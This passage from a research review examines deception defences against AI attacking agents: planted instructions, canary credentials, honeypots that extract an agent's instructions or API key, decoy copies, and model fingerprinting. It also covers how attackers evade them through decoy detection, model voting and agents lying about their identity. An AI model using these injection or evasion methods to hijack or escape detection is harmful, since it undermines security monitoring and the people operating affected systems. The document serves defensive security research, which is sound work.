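Mantis places its text in separate decoys. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes CHeaT, a tool that spreads misleading text through the real system, for instance in log files, settings, file names and hidden comments on web pages. CHeaT has 15 techniques in three groups.

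| Group | What the techniques do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Cloak | Hide or falsify details such as software versions, or lead the agent towards other machines | Stop or delay |
| Honey | Offer bait that a skilled person would avoid, or passwords that a model copies differently from a person | Detect |
| Trap | Overload the model, send it in circles, provoke a refusal, change its goal or get it to run code | Stop, delay or detect |

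Changing the agent's role or goal is the only technique that requires prompt injection. Most of the others rely on false information. The technique that runs code is similar to the Mantis counterstrike and raises the same legal problem when the code runs on the attacker's machine.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues first measured how agents responded to a single altered item. They tested three agents with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, using 4,233 altered items. The average success rate ranged from 55% to 68% across the models. For false information, "success" meant that the agent recorded the falsehood in its notes. An agent can record a false version number and still break into the system another way, so these rates don't show how many attacks failed.

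They also estimate that the chance of fooling Llama at least once rises above 95% after five traps. That estimate is probably too high because the traps, like several texts aimed at one AI analyst, are unlikely to succeed or fail independently of one another.

A second test measured complete attacks on 11 practice machines (five easy, four medium and two hard). PentestGPT, one of the three agents, used GPT-4o to attack each machine three times with ten altered items in place and three times without. It never got into a defended machine, so the paper claims 100% success for the defence. But it never got into four of the machines without the defence either, so only the other seven can show an effect. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues report 14 break-ins across the 33 undefended runs. The drop from 14 to none is still strong evidence that the defence works against that agent and model.

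Rewriting the texts as prompt injections helped with a few techniques, such as provoking a refusal or changing the agent's goal, but generally lowered success, often because the model or its provider detected an attempt at manipulation. Even in tests on models from 2024, a believable false statement often worked better than an order.

CHeaT may also mislead the defender's own AI tools, a drawback that Mantis largely avoids. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues require that their changes leave the system working and readable for its legitimate users, so they put text where people rarely look. The defender's tools may still read it. For example, a false log entry that every known flaw has been repaired could mislead an intruder's agent but also lead the company's own security assistant to treat an unpatched server as safe.

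### A honeypot on the open internet

In all the tests so far, the researchers ran the agents themselves. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) looked for agents run by real attackers. They put deliberately vulnerable servers on the internet at ten addresses in several countries, gave some of them names that suggested government or defence work, and listed them on search engines that hackers use. The servers accepted remote logins and contained planted text in their greetings, the output of common commands and some files.

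The planted text separated language models from ordinary scripts by including a request that required understanding a sentence, such as entering an unusual command or answering a simple general-knowledge question. A script would ignore the request and continue through its fixed list of commands. If the visitor complied, the server sent a second request for the visitor's original instructions, which might reveal what the attacker had told the agent to do.

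A person can also read and answer such a question, so the researchers used response time to separate models from people. In their tests, agents using GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read the text and type. Most scripts also respond in under 1.7 seconds, so the two tests have to be used together. An agent should both understand the text and respond within that time.

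In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight possible AI agents. One visitor complied with the planted text and had a median response time of 1.7 seconds, so it passed both tests, although it didn't reveal its instructions. Another complied but often took more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov think this visitor was probably a person who happened to follow the request, though it could have been a slow agent.

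By December 2025, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* had recorded 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents that passed the text test and three confirmed agents that also passed the timing test, according to the latest counts on its public page. The 14 detections came from only seven internet addresses, and three of those addresses accounted for ten detections, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers. The three confirmed detections came from addresses in Hong Kong, Poland and Singapore, but the attackers may have been elsewhere.

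An interaction is one attempt to engage with the server, and the busiest address made 156,368 of them, so these figures don't mean that only one attacker in a million used AI. The first 8.1 million interactions included eight potential agents and the next 8.5 million included six, which is surprising because other evidence suggests that attackers were using agents more over this period. By mid-2026, Fetterman was describing agent-assisted intrusions as common.

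Several explanations are possible. Reworr and Volkov point out that their servers cover a tiny part of the internet and that capable attackers may prefer more valuable targets. They also looked only for autonomous agents, so they would usually have missed a person who used a model for advice. The count excludes any agent that ignores the planted text, and an agent whose model reasons at length before acting could fail the timing test. In *Hunting for AI Hackers*, an account of the project, Reworr acknowledges that attackers could add delays on purpose, but argues that this would make mass attacks much slower. Reworr adds that slow agents would still be counted as potential agents, though this is true only if they obey the planted text.

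### Current models and the older success rates

Developers have good reason to make models resist planted instructions, because criminals can also use such instructions to hijack a customer's assistant. Any improvement also protects attackers who use those models. Heckel predicted in 2024 that such improvements would weaken the simpler forms of his defence. In November 2026, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues wrote that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist injection, and that defences based on injection have to contend with this. Their view deserves some weight because the group includes creators of both Mantis and the honeypot.

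In newer tests on AI analysts, Choi and colleagues found that direct orders hidden in malware never worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Talos found that even the best techniques it tried usually failed. An analyst has a different task from an attacking agent, so these results can't replace the 95% that Mantis achieved. But they too make it unlikely that a direct order would work nearly as well on a current agent as it did on GPT-4o.

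A defender would need more planted texts if agents obeyed them less often. At a 95% success rate, one is usually enough. If a current agent obeyed only 10% of the texts it read, ten texts would give about a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰), provided they worked independently and the agent read all ten before reaching anything valuable.

Defenders have one advantage over malware authors who plant instructions for AI analysts. An attacking agent reads many replies in one session, so a decoy can send a second text if the first fails. The defender can also buy access to the leading commercial models and test texts on them beforehand, much as Nasr and colleagues made repeated attempts to get past published defences. But the defender has to guess which model and harness the attacker will use.

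Attackers do not necessarily use the model that best resists planted instructions. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues cite a campaign in which the attacker ran DeepSeek in a harness called Hermes Agent, according to the security company Palo Alto Networks, which identified both from files the attacker had left exposed. Attackers who choose a model because it is cheap, openly available or unlikely to refuse may end up with one that is easier to hijack. This is not guaranteed, and a harness can add its own protection.

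Protecting an agent against planted instructions doesn't necessarily protect it against false information. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested two standard protections against prompt injection on an agent using GPT-4o: a reminder of its task and markers around untrusted text. The reminder cut the success rate of texts written as injections from 70% to 56%, and the markers cut it to 61%. The success rate of texts that contained no injection rose from 63% to between 70% and 72%. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues have since turned to decoys that work without a successful injection.

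## Decoys and false responses that contain no planted instructions

A decoy can mislead an attacking agent without containing any instructions. For instance, an agent may find a fake password in a settings file and try it. Security teams used such decoys against people long before language models existed, so it is unclear whether they count as adversarial examples.

Most decoys and false responses that contain no planted instructions are not adversarial examples. An adversarial example makes a model misjudge something whose real content hasn't changed. For example, a person can see that an altered browser icon is still a browser icon. A fake password in a decoy file is false information. Nothing in the file shows that the password is fake, so a careful person might believe it too, and a model that tries it has read the file correctly.

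In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) similarly separate planted instructions from false evidence, such as fake results and decoy pages. They point out that a person or an agent can reject false evidence by testing it. Adversarial training therefore doesn't help an attacker whose model already reads a password correctly. The attacker has to find out whether the password works, and if it is a canary credential (a planted one with no legitimate use), trying it raises the alarm.

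### Three cases near the line

Some fake credentials resemble adversarial examples because a person and a model read the same string differently, which an ordinary canary credential doesn't require. For example, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues designed passwords containing control characters, so that what a person sees on the screen differs from the text a model receives.

A false error message is a decoy if it comes from a source that would normally report the error. For example, a person would probably also believe a server's message that it is out of service. The fake system messages in the Gaslight malware instead imitated the AI analyst's own harness. They are prompt injection because they relied on the model mistaking their source. Some error messages fall between decoys and prompt injection, such as a notice that a page requires an access key. Real servers often send this notice, but it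 also suggests what the agent should do next. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, who use messages of this kind, describe the boundary with prompt injection as fuzzy.

A response tailored to the agent's last step can consist entirely of ordinary false statements. A defender can choose those statements with the kind of search that produces adversarial examples, by trying several on a substitute model, keeping the one that steers it best, and hoping that the effect transfers to the attacker's model. The search makes the response more likely to steer a model, but the response is still a decoy because it would also be false to a human reader.

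### Decoys beside a real weakness

*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) tested tailored responses in October 2026 on a web application with two addresses that an attacker could probe, one with a real database flaw and one that was a decoy. AgentTrap first gives a visitor to the decoy only a vague sign of weakness. If the visitor keeps probing, a language model writes more promising responses that fit the earlier ones and the real application's behaviour. Eventually the decoy returns a false message that an access key is required, which is meant to make the agent send the key it uses to reach its own language model.

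Wang, Yu and Sun ran eight attacking agents three times with each of two language models. The agents exploited the real flaw in 46 of 48 runs (95.8%) without a defence and in 38 of 48 (79.2%) with AgentTrap. With a decoy that always gave the same response, they exploited it in 44 of 48.

Results varied widely between agents. Four of the eight broke in every time, with or without AgentTrap. Two agents, CAI and PentestAgent, accounted for five of the eight break-ins that AgentTrap apparently prevented, all while running on the cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Only these two gave up their keys, in all six runs with that model and in three of six with the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Claude models recognised the request as an attempt to steal a credential and refused. Another agent, Strix, couldn't have sent its key even if its model had agreed, because its tools ran in a separate environment without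 access to the key. With only three runs per combination, the exact percentages could easily change in a repeat.

A larger effect came from the decoy in *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Hints in a website's responses pointed to a fake maintenance login, which led to an imitation of an operating system. Most of this system doesn't exist until the agent looks for it. If the agent opens a settings file, a small language model invents the contents, which may include a database address and an account name. Ordinary software checks that these details fit everything the agent has already seen, then records them so that the agent will find the account if it looks for it later.

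To train the small model, the researchers had another model play the attacker. They generated three responses to each of the attacker's actions, simulated what it would do next after each, and kept the response most likely to keep it engaged. This search, described above, transferred to four attacking models that were not used in the training: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3.

Each of those models attacked 15 web applications with real, published flaws, which gives 60 pairings of model and application. The researchers counted a pairing as a successful attack if at least one of three runs exploited the real flaw.

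| Defence | Successful attacks, of 60 | Share of the agents' actions spent on the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | – |
| 13 fixed lures | 29 | – |
| Cowrie, a fake system prepared in advance | 19 | 15.6% |
| HoneyLLMd, whose responses come from a language model | 13 | 28.4% |
| AgentSnare | 0 | 49.9% |

The fixed lures included false version numbers, fake credentials and planted instructions modelled on those of Mantis and CHeaT. The agents did not respond to eight of the 13, and wasted one or two actions on each of the other five. This fits other evidence that planted instructions work less well on newer models, but it is not a full test of Mantis, which sends its instruction only after the agent exploits a decoy.

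AgentSnare cut the number of pairings in which the agents succeeded from 29 of 60 to none, which is a strong result. The other 31 pairings are not evidence that it prevented anything, since the agents failed in those even without a defence. The researchers also tested AgentSnare against the attacking agent from *Rouxii* (2026), which looks for signs of a decoy. That agent exploited none of the 15 protected applications, but it exploited only three of them without a defence.

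However, the real flaw stayed open throughout, and each run ended after 200 actions. An agent that uses half of those in a decoy has fewer left for the real target, so an attacker who paid for longer runs might get through. Most of the agents also seem to have wrongly treated the task as finished, since 89.5% of their claims to have finished it relied on evidence from the decoy. A real attacker might discover later that the stolen data was worthless and start again.

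### Moving the attacker to a copy

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a defence that doesn't depend on the attacker preferring the decoy. The defender makes a complete copy of the application with its own storage and a fake secret. Once the system decides that a visitor is an attacker, it redirects all of that visitor's activity to the copy.

Two language-model agents prepare the decoys before any attack. The first reads the application's source code and settings and lists up to ten places where an attack seems likely. The second uses that list to design fake pages, fake credentials and hints that lead to them. During an attack, ordinary software called a router classifies each visitor as normal, suspect or confirmed. Visitors become suspect if they send an attack pattern or a burst of requests for missing pages. They are confirmed as attackers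 if they use a fake credential, open a fake page or send an attack pattern to one of the predicted weak points.

Roh and colleagues compared three conditions: no defence, this fixed plan, and an extended version in which a language model adds decoys during the attack and the router has extra rules for confirming attackers. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ARTEX is an attack framework released in July 2026 that criminals and spies were using by late August.

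| Attacker and tasks | Real target compromised: no defence | Fixed plan | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is the weakest evidence, because the researchers developed the defence using that attacker and those tasks. The last row is stronger evidence, because none of the 20 tasks influenced the design. In the middle row, only 31 of the 40 runs with the fixed plan were valid, mostly because ARTEX used a forbidden web tool. None of the invalid runs that the researchers recorded compromised the real target either.

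ARTEX's attacks often still worked, but on the copy. With the fixed plan, ARTEX broke into the copy on 14 of the first 40 tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. The router had typically confirmed ARTEX as an attacker after five or six requests, in under 30 seconds.

Decoys were only partly responsible for this. In 17 of the 31 valid runs on the first set of tasks, the confirming sign was an attack pattern at a predicted weak point, and in the other 14 it was a fake page or other decoy. An ordinary filter could monitor the same weak points without any decoys. Roh and colleagues also didn't test a router that simply blocked confirmed attackers, and they say their results don't show an advantage over blocking.

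A copy may still have one advantage over blocking, because a blocked attacker knows that something has gone wrong and can return from another address, while an attacker on the copy may leave believing the attack worked. ARTEX reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of the 120 tasks with a defence. But the router in these tests never had to tell visitors apart, because all the attacker's traffic arrived through a separate channel. On a public website, an attacker who changed address would count as a new visitor and reach the real application again.

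### Agents that recognise a trap and use it anyway

In five of those 30 reports, ARTEX called one planted item a decoy and still presented another as genuine. Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai had found a related pattern earlier in 2026, in a study that the company summarises in *Hacking the Hackers* (2026). They showed 174 imitation listings of files, web requests and server responses to 21 models, and asked each model to mark the lines it would attack and the lines it thought were traps.

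The models chose to attack the traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human security testers. Even when a model's reasoning identified a target as a trap, the model attacked it 73% of the time. Models that recognised more traps were no better at avoiding them. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the trap in 98% of cases and attacked it in 73%, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned it in 10% and attacked it in 68%.

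These figures probably overstate how recklessly a live agent would behave. As hrbrmstr (2026) points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, each model answered in a single turn with no tools or memory. There was no penalty for marking a suspicious line, so it made sense to mark anything that might be worth a look. In a real intrusion, an agent that touched the trap could lose its access.

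Even so, the study shows why a decoy can work without deceiving anyone. A canary credential raises the alarm whether the agent took it for real or was only exploring. Diverting the agent is harder. Traps reduced the human testers' attacks on real weaknesses by 22% but had no statistically clear effect on the models, which could mark both the trap and the real weakness. A live agent has a limited number of steps, which may be why AgentSnare diverted agents although the questionnaire found no such effect. The fixed lures in the AgentSnare tests barely diverted them.

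A defender can also exploit an agent's caution. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) describes tests on Amazon's cloud service in which the company planted a fake security report that labelled real targets as canaries. Some agents then treated the real targets as canaries and stopped early. Across four models, the number of runs in which an agent reached at least one objective fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. The comparison runs already had ordinary canaries, so the report itself seems to have caused the drop.

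Tracebit sells decoys, and the four models in that comparison were among the easiest to stop. When the company used all nine techniques together, OpenAI's Astra still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs. According to hrbrmstr, an earlier Tracebit study found that telling agents about possible decoys sharply reduced their success, which conflicts with the finding that models attack traps they have recognised. The questionnaire and the live tests differ in too many ways to show why, so the effect of caution needs more study.

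### A control for ordinary hardening

In these tests, the real weakness stayed open in every condition. A defender who knows about a weakness can close it, and Ghifiardi tested how much a decoy adds once it is closed. For *Optional Traps*, published in November 2026, he built a small service that released synthetic records to anyone with the right key. A debugging page leaked that key.

In a first trial, a model that is small by current standards (9.7 billion parameters) faced decoys placed elsewhere on the service. It ignored them, read the leaked key and exported the records in six requests, once with fixed decoys and once with decoys that adapted to the agent. Ghifiardi concluded that the bait had to be on the attacker's path, and put a canary credential where the leak had been.

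He then ran the main experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, with 20 sessions for each of three conditions. An agent that used the canary was cut off for 15 minutes.

| Condition | What the debugging page returned | Sessions with data theft | Sessions in which the attacker was cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened | "Not found" | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
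| Hardened, with a canary | A fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Ghifiardi matched the sessions in sets of three, and in all 20 sets the baseline agent stole the data while the agent facing the canary didn't. If the two conditions had been equally safe, the chance of all 20 differences pointing the same way would be 2 × 0.5²⁰, or about two in a million, so the difference is real. But the middle row shows that closing the leak is enough to explain it, so the experiment doesn't show that the canary itself prevented the thefts. The canary did add detection, identifying the attacker and cutting it off in 19 sessions, while the hardened service without a canary just returned an error.

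A study that compares a decoy only with no defence can't separate these effects. If installing the decoy also removes or hides a real weakness, the measured benefit may come from that ordinary repair. AgentTrap and AgentSnare don't have this problem, since both left the flaw in place. Their results apply when the defender doesn't know about the flaw or hasn't had time to repair it. The useful comparison in that case would be with other measures that need no knowledge of the flaw, such as blocking anyone who touches a decoy.

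Ghifiardi's experiment also couldn't have shown that the canary prevents theft, because closing the leak had already reduced theft to zero. Real systems usually have more than one weakness, and cutting an attacker off early might stop it from finding the next one. Testing this would require a target with a second flaw that stays open in all the conditions.

The results come from one artificial service and two small models, and the agents in the main experiment already knew where to look. A stronger model might recognise the canary or find a way into the service that neither small model noticed. Even for this model and task, a result of 0 of 20 is compatible with a true theft rate of up to about 16%.

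In a separate test on Google's cloud service, Ghifiardi connected a decoy login to the software that controls access. The attacker held a valid key but lost access within about 0.3 seconds of logging in to the decoy. A legitimate program using the same service completed all 100 of its requests.

### Identifying the attacker's model and harness

If decoys are best at detection, a defender might use them to learn about the attacker. Anyone who wants to plant instructions has to guess which model and harness an agent uses, and *Say Shibboleth* describes decoys that can help to find out. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues require the agent to behave in a way that helps identify it before it can get something it is searching for, such as a set of access keys.

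Some decoys are fake services that refuse to open a connection until the client names the model it runs on. Agents often start by giving the name of a retired model or a placeholder, so the services reject the most common of these names. The first accepted name alone identified the model in 84% to 90% of runs, depending on the decoy.

Other decoys require the agent to write something, such as a note explaining why it needs the keys. Software then compares short sequences of characters in the note with samples from known models. This comparison alone identified the right model in 45% of runs on one decoy and 54% on another, compared with about 7% for guessing among 15 models. Using the name when there was an acceptable one, and the writing otherwise, raised accuracy to between 90% and 92%.

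An agent's behaviour can show which harness it uses. Some harnesses hide part of any password before the model sees it, so an agent that tries the shortened version shows which harness it has. Harnesses also differ in how long they wait for a slow reply and whether they send several requests at once. The researchers used such signs to correctly identify which of four harnesses an agent was using in 92% of runs.

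Five models gave their true names to the decoy in 14 of 15 runs, but never in 30 runs with a published prompt injection that asked for the same information. The agents recognised the injection as an attack, and in 12 of the 21 runs that the researchers checked for this, they then called the server a trap. The comparison used only one injection, so a better one might have worked.

Asking an agent which model it is stops working if the attacker tells it to lie. In one test, lying reduced the accuracy of identifying models by their declared names from 95% to 8%, while accuracy based on their writing fell only from 81% to 77%. The writing figures may be higher than the earlier ones because this test used only six models and one task. The researchers suggest believing a declared name only if it belongs to a model for which they have writing samples. This rule raised the accuracy of combining names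 and writing from 8% to 79%, but all the false names in the test belonged to models without writing samples. An agent that falsely claimed to be one of the sampled models would still be misidentified.

Most of the 15 models tested agreed to attack, and the set included few of the leading commercial models. Claude Opus 5 ran only in the Claude Code harness, which no other model used, so the tests can't fully separate the model's effect from the harness's. Knowing which model an attacker uses lets the defender test other decoys on that model or follow similar attacks over time, but it doesn't reveal who is behind the attack, since many people use the same models.

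### Legitimate agents that take the bait

Canaries are useful as alarms because only an intruder should touch them. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on generating convincing ones, states the usual assumption that any interaction with a decoy is an unambiguous breach of policy. Ghifiardi found a counterexample when he put a legitimate agent on the same service as a group of attacking agents. The legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it read the debugging page anyway, used the key it found there instead, and lost its access.

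This happened in one of three trials with a legitimate agent that used a language model. In another, the agent saw the bait and left it alone, and in the third it ran out of time. Three trials are too few to estimate a rate, but even a low rate could matter where most agents are legitimate. Suppose a service handles 10,000 agent sessions, ten of which are attacks. If 95% of the attackers and 1% of the legitimate agents use the canary, it will flag nine or ten attackers and about 100 legitimate agents, so more than 90% of the alarms will be false.

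Ghifiardi therefore treats use of the bait as a strong sign of an attack but not proof, and recommends responses that are limited and easy to reverse. His 15-minute block affected only the agent that had used the canary. The router built by Roh and colleagues, however, never moves a visitor back from the copy. A customer whom it wrongly confirmed would keep using the copy, and anything they saved would presumably go there. In 117 test runs, a harmless program that followed links became suspect twice and was never confirmed, but it didn't log in, search or upload files as a customer would.

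False information can also waste a legitimate agent's time without triggering any alarm. Golinelli and colleagues had agents solve practice hacking puzzles with added fake results, decoy pages and misleading hints, some of them worded as instructions. Agents that still found the answer typically needed about 20 more turns, and other agents submitted a fake answer. A company's own security agents would face the same problems when they inspected a system full of decoys, and a fake report like Tracebit's could persuade them to leave a real weakness unrepaired. The company could give its agents a list of the decoys, but an intruder who found the list would know what to avoid.

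## How attackers can adapt to these defences

Attackers can probably undo a defence's effect easily for much of the malware described so far, contrary to the fifth premise behind the proposal to fool malware. How long a defence lasts depends mostly on which side can still make changes once the other can't.

### The order of moves

A defender normally has to alter a screen, a file or a server's responses before the malware arrives. The attacker can then study the altered version and adapt in any of four ways.

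| Response | What it costs | Who can afford it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter what the model reads | One standard operation on a picture, or a few lines of code or prompt for text | Almost anyone, but an attacking agent can't filter out false statements that look like the true ones it needs |
| Change models | A new setting if the model is remote, or a new release if the program carries it | Attacking agents and malware that queries a model. It is harder for DeepLocker, because a new network means a new key and a newly encrypted payload |
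| Retrain the model | Collecting and labelling altered inputs, plus computing time | Malware with a small model of its own, such as the icon-clicking prototype. Attackers can't retrain most commercial language models to order |
| Stop using a model for that step | Writing fixed code, or a person's time | The icon-clicking prototype and LAMEHUG. An autonomous agent would need a person to take over |

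Malware already on victims' computers adapts more slowly than an attacking agent controlled by an operator. If an altered icon makes the malware click on the wrong thing, its author may never learn why, and the installed copies will keep failing until the author sends an update. A defender who has captured a copy can also compute the perturbation using the malware's own model. An agent's model and prompt stay on the attacker's side, so the operator can change both between two commands.

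### Photo cloaking

The clearest argument that the side that moves later wins comes from face recognition. Some companies identify people using photos collected from the web. A typical system turns each photo into a list of numbers and gives a new photo the name attached to the closest stored list. Two free tools, Fawkes (July 2020) and LowKey (January 2021), let people perturb their photos before posting them, so that the stored numbers are wrong and the system later fails to recognise an ordinary picture of the same person. This is called cloaking. It perturbs the stored photos, whereas a normal adversarial example perturbs the picture the system has to identify.

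In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested both tools on photographs of 530 celebrities. An ordinary system misidentified people who had cloaked all their posted photos 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else. The researchers then used the tools to cloak photos of half the celebrities and trained the system to give the cloaked and original versions similar numbers. After that, it recognised people who had cloaked their photos as reliably as it recognised the average person.

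Overcoming photo cloaking is easier than adversarially training a malware detector, because a malware author can respond to each new detector with a new alteration, while a posted photo stays as it is. The researchers also trained a model that detected cloaked photos with 99.8% precision and recall. A company could use such a detector to discard cloaked photos, and the police could use it to find people who are trying to hide.

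The company may not need to know that cloaking exists. An updated version of Fawkes, released in April 2021, always fooled the model it was designed to defeat, but it failed against MagFace, a model that had appeared a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a version of OpenAI's CLIP that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had adapted to recognise faces. A company that has stored the photos can therefore wait for a better model and run it on the old collection.

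Updating Fawkes doesn't restore the protection. When half of a person's photos carried the old perturbation and half the new one, the model that the new version targets had an error rate of only 6%. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that cloaking can't lead to an arms race, because the user can't take back a perturbation once a company has copied the photo. They recommend legislation instead.

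Robust models can be less accurate on ordinary photos, but the researchers found a way around this that takes little extra computation. The system runs its most accurate model first and uses the robust one only when the first has low confidence, which happened with fewer than 2% of unaltered photos. A malware author could combine two models in the same way.

The models in these tests are now old. The tests also made the company's task easier by covering one cloaked user at a time and using neatly cropped photos. Jia and colleagues showed in August 2026 that perturbed pictures still transfer well between models of the same period, but this doesn't show whether a picture posted today will fool the models of 2028.

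### What a defender can change

People can't take back a photo they have posted, but the owner of a computer can redraw its icons every night, and a server can give every visitor a different response. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say that the advantage shifts to people when they alter what a system sees at the moment of recognition, for instance by changing their appearance in front of a camera. By then the system's owner has already chosen a model, and the person can adapt to it.

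Changing a defence quickly helps against malware that carries its model, but it helps less against an attacking agent, whose operator can respond just as quickly. Attackers can also keep some altered inputs and analyse them later, as they can with a photo posted online. An eavesdropper can record traffic protected by Mockingbird and analyse it years later with a better model. Malware can send screenshots to the attacker, who can then try one model after another on them. By contrast, a canary credential only has to work once, because the attacker can't undo the alarm by changing models.

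Frequent changes help only if the attacker hasn't trained on that kind of change. Fawkes and LowKey make a different perturbation for every photo, yet the retrained system could recognise people in photos it had never seen, because the same tools had altered them. A defender who redraws the icons every night with the same public program would have the same problem. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that secret randomness for each user might prevent such retraining, but they call designing such a tool an open problem and say that a company could still wait for a better model.

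Many defenders are free to change their decoys but don't. An internet-wide scan that *Rouxii* cites identified 7,605 decoys by sending each a single packet of data, and 27% of them had gone without an update for 31 months.

Automation could make decoys easier to replace. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues call deception a "depreciating asset", because each use gives attackers a chance to learn the trick. They therefore built a system in which a language model designs a decoy, other agents attack it, and a further model revises it. After each attack, the system asks the attacking agent whether it suspected a trap and why it acted as it did. They built the system to identify attackers' models, but it could also produce decoys for other purposes. Attackers could also automate their own adaptation and practise on the published decoys.

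### Voting among several models

An attacker who doesn't know which model a defender has prepared for can ask several and act only when most of them agree. Suppose a planted text misleads each of four models with probability p, independently of the others, and the defence works only if it misleads at least three. There are four ways to mislead exactly three models and one way to mislead all four, so the defence works with probability

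4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

The defender's chance is 31% at p = 0.5 and 82% at p = 0.8, so voting helps the attacker most when the text is weak. At p = 0.35, the rate Talos measured for its best texts against AI analysts, the defender's chance would fall to about 13%. Above roughly p = 0.77, voting makes the attacker slightly worse off than relying on one model.

This example uses illustrative numbers, not measured ones, and its weakest assumption is that the models make mistakes independently. Inputs that mislead one model often mislead others, so the four models tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose half of all planted texts mislead each model 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time. The texts still mislead each model 50% of the time on average, but the chance of misleading at least three models rises from 31% to about 48%. If the models always agreed, the chance would be 50% and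 the extra models would not help the attacker. An attacker would need models that make different mistakes, which is hard to arrange when developers train them on similar data.

According to Fetterman, CLOSEDQUORUM takes the action with the most votes, so a defender could sometimes win the vote by fooling only two of its four models. Voting is much easier when the models choose from a short list, as CLOSEDQUORUM's do. Four attacking agents that write their own commands might produce four different commands with the same purpose, and the harness would need a way to determine which of them count as the same vote.

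### Recognising and skipping decoys

Attackers can also try to recognise a decoy before it does them any harm. *SoK* (2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, classifies the signs that give decoys away and discusses which ones a language model could help hide.

The tests in *Rouxii* suggest that an attacker may need only a better prompt. *Rouxii* tested an attacking agent with three open models against combinations of real services and well-known open-source decoys, which imitated a remote login, an industrial controller and a fuel-tank gauge. When its prompt included specific clues about how such decoys behave, the agent correctly identified 97% of the decoys (979 of 1,008), compared with 19% (189 of 1,008) without the clues. The agent's tools picked up the same signs in almost every run, with or without the clues, but the models usually failed to interpret those signs unless they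 had the clues.

The agent mistook a real login service for a decoy in 1 of 142 cases with the clues and in 7 of 142 without them, so the clues didn't make it call everything a decoy. However, the researchers wrote the clues for the same decoys they deployed. If a defender built a new decoy or changed the details of an old one, some of the clues would no longer apply. The researchers also had no real industrial equipment, so they couldn't measure how often the agent would mistake a real controller for a fake one.

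Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, tested whether recognising decoys helps an attacker who can spend only a fixed amount on the model. They used eight decoys and 12 real, vulnerable machines. Before the agent attacked a machine, ordinary software sent unusual messages to that machine and compared its replies with those of known decoys. This check rejected four of the eight decoys and none of the real machines. The agent ranked the remaining machines by how real they looked, how serious their flaws were and how much it had already spent on them.

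After any successful break-in, a second check tested whether commands behaved consistently and whether the machine could send data to a computer the attacker controlled. If the machine failed this check, the agent left. This cut the average cost of entering a decoy from $0.50 to about $0.04. The next table gives the average number of real machines that the agent broke into and confirmed as real, over three runs at each budget.

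| Budget | Agent that skips suspected decoys | Equal budget for each machine | Machines chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| $2 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| $3 | 2.33 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| $4 | 2.66 | 2.33 | 1.66 |
| $5 | 3.66 | 3.00 | 2.33 |

With a $5 budget, the agent that skipped decoys broke into only two more machines over three runs than the agent that divided its budget equally. The agent used o3-mini, an old model that could break into at most four of the 12 real machines, so a stronger model might benefit more from skipping decoys. The second check correctly classified all 16 machines it examined, partly because Xie and colleagues had set up the real machines to allow outgoing connections and the decoys to block them. In practice, the check would often lack this advantage.

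These results seem to conflict with Horizon3.ai's study, *Hacking the Hackers*, in which models attacked traps they had already recognised. When the models suspected a trap, they avoided it only 20% of the time. This is probably because recognising a trap and avoiding it are separate steps. The study's questionnaire did not penalise models for touching a trap, while Xie and colleagues built a rule that made the agent leave. An attacker has to add such a rule, but doing so takes little work.

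Avoiding bait also hinders an attacker when the bait is on the only path. In *Optional Traps*, an agent could ignore decoys beside a real leak and lose nothing. When the canary replaced the leak, an agent that refused to touch it would have escaped detection but had no key to try.

### Making real systems look like decoys

If attackers skip anything that looks like a decoy, a defender could make real systems look like decoys. One simple way is to block a real server's outgoing connections. The server would then fail the second check used by Xie and colleagues, and the agent would leave after breaking in. Blocking connections that a server doesn't need is good practice anyway, so this disguise takes little extra work and still helps if the attacker isn't fooled.

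Other signs are harder to copy. In the *Rouxii* tests, some models became suspicious when a login service accepted nonsensical names and passwords, which would be dangerous to allow on a real server. A defender can safely copy odd dates or a strange greeting, but an attacker can learn to ignore those and rely on the signs that are unsafe to copy.

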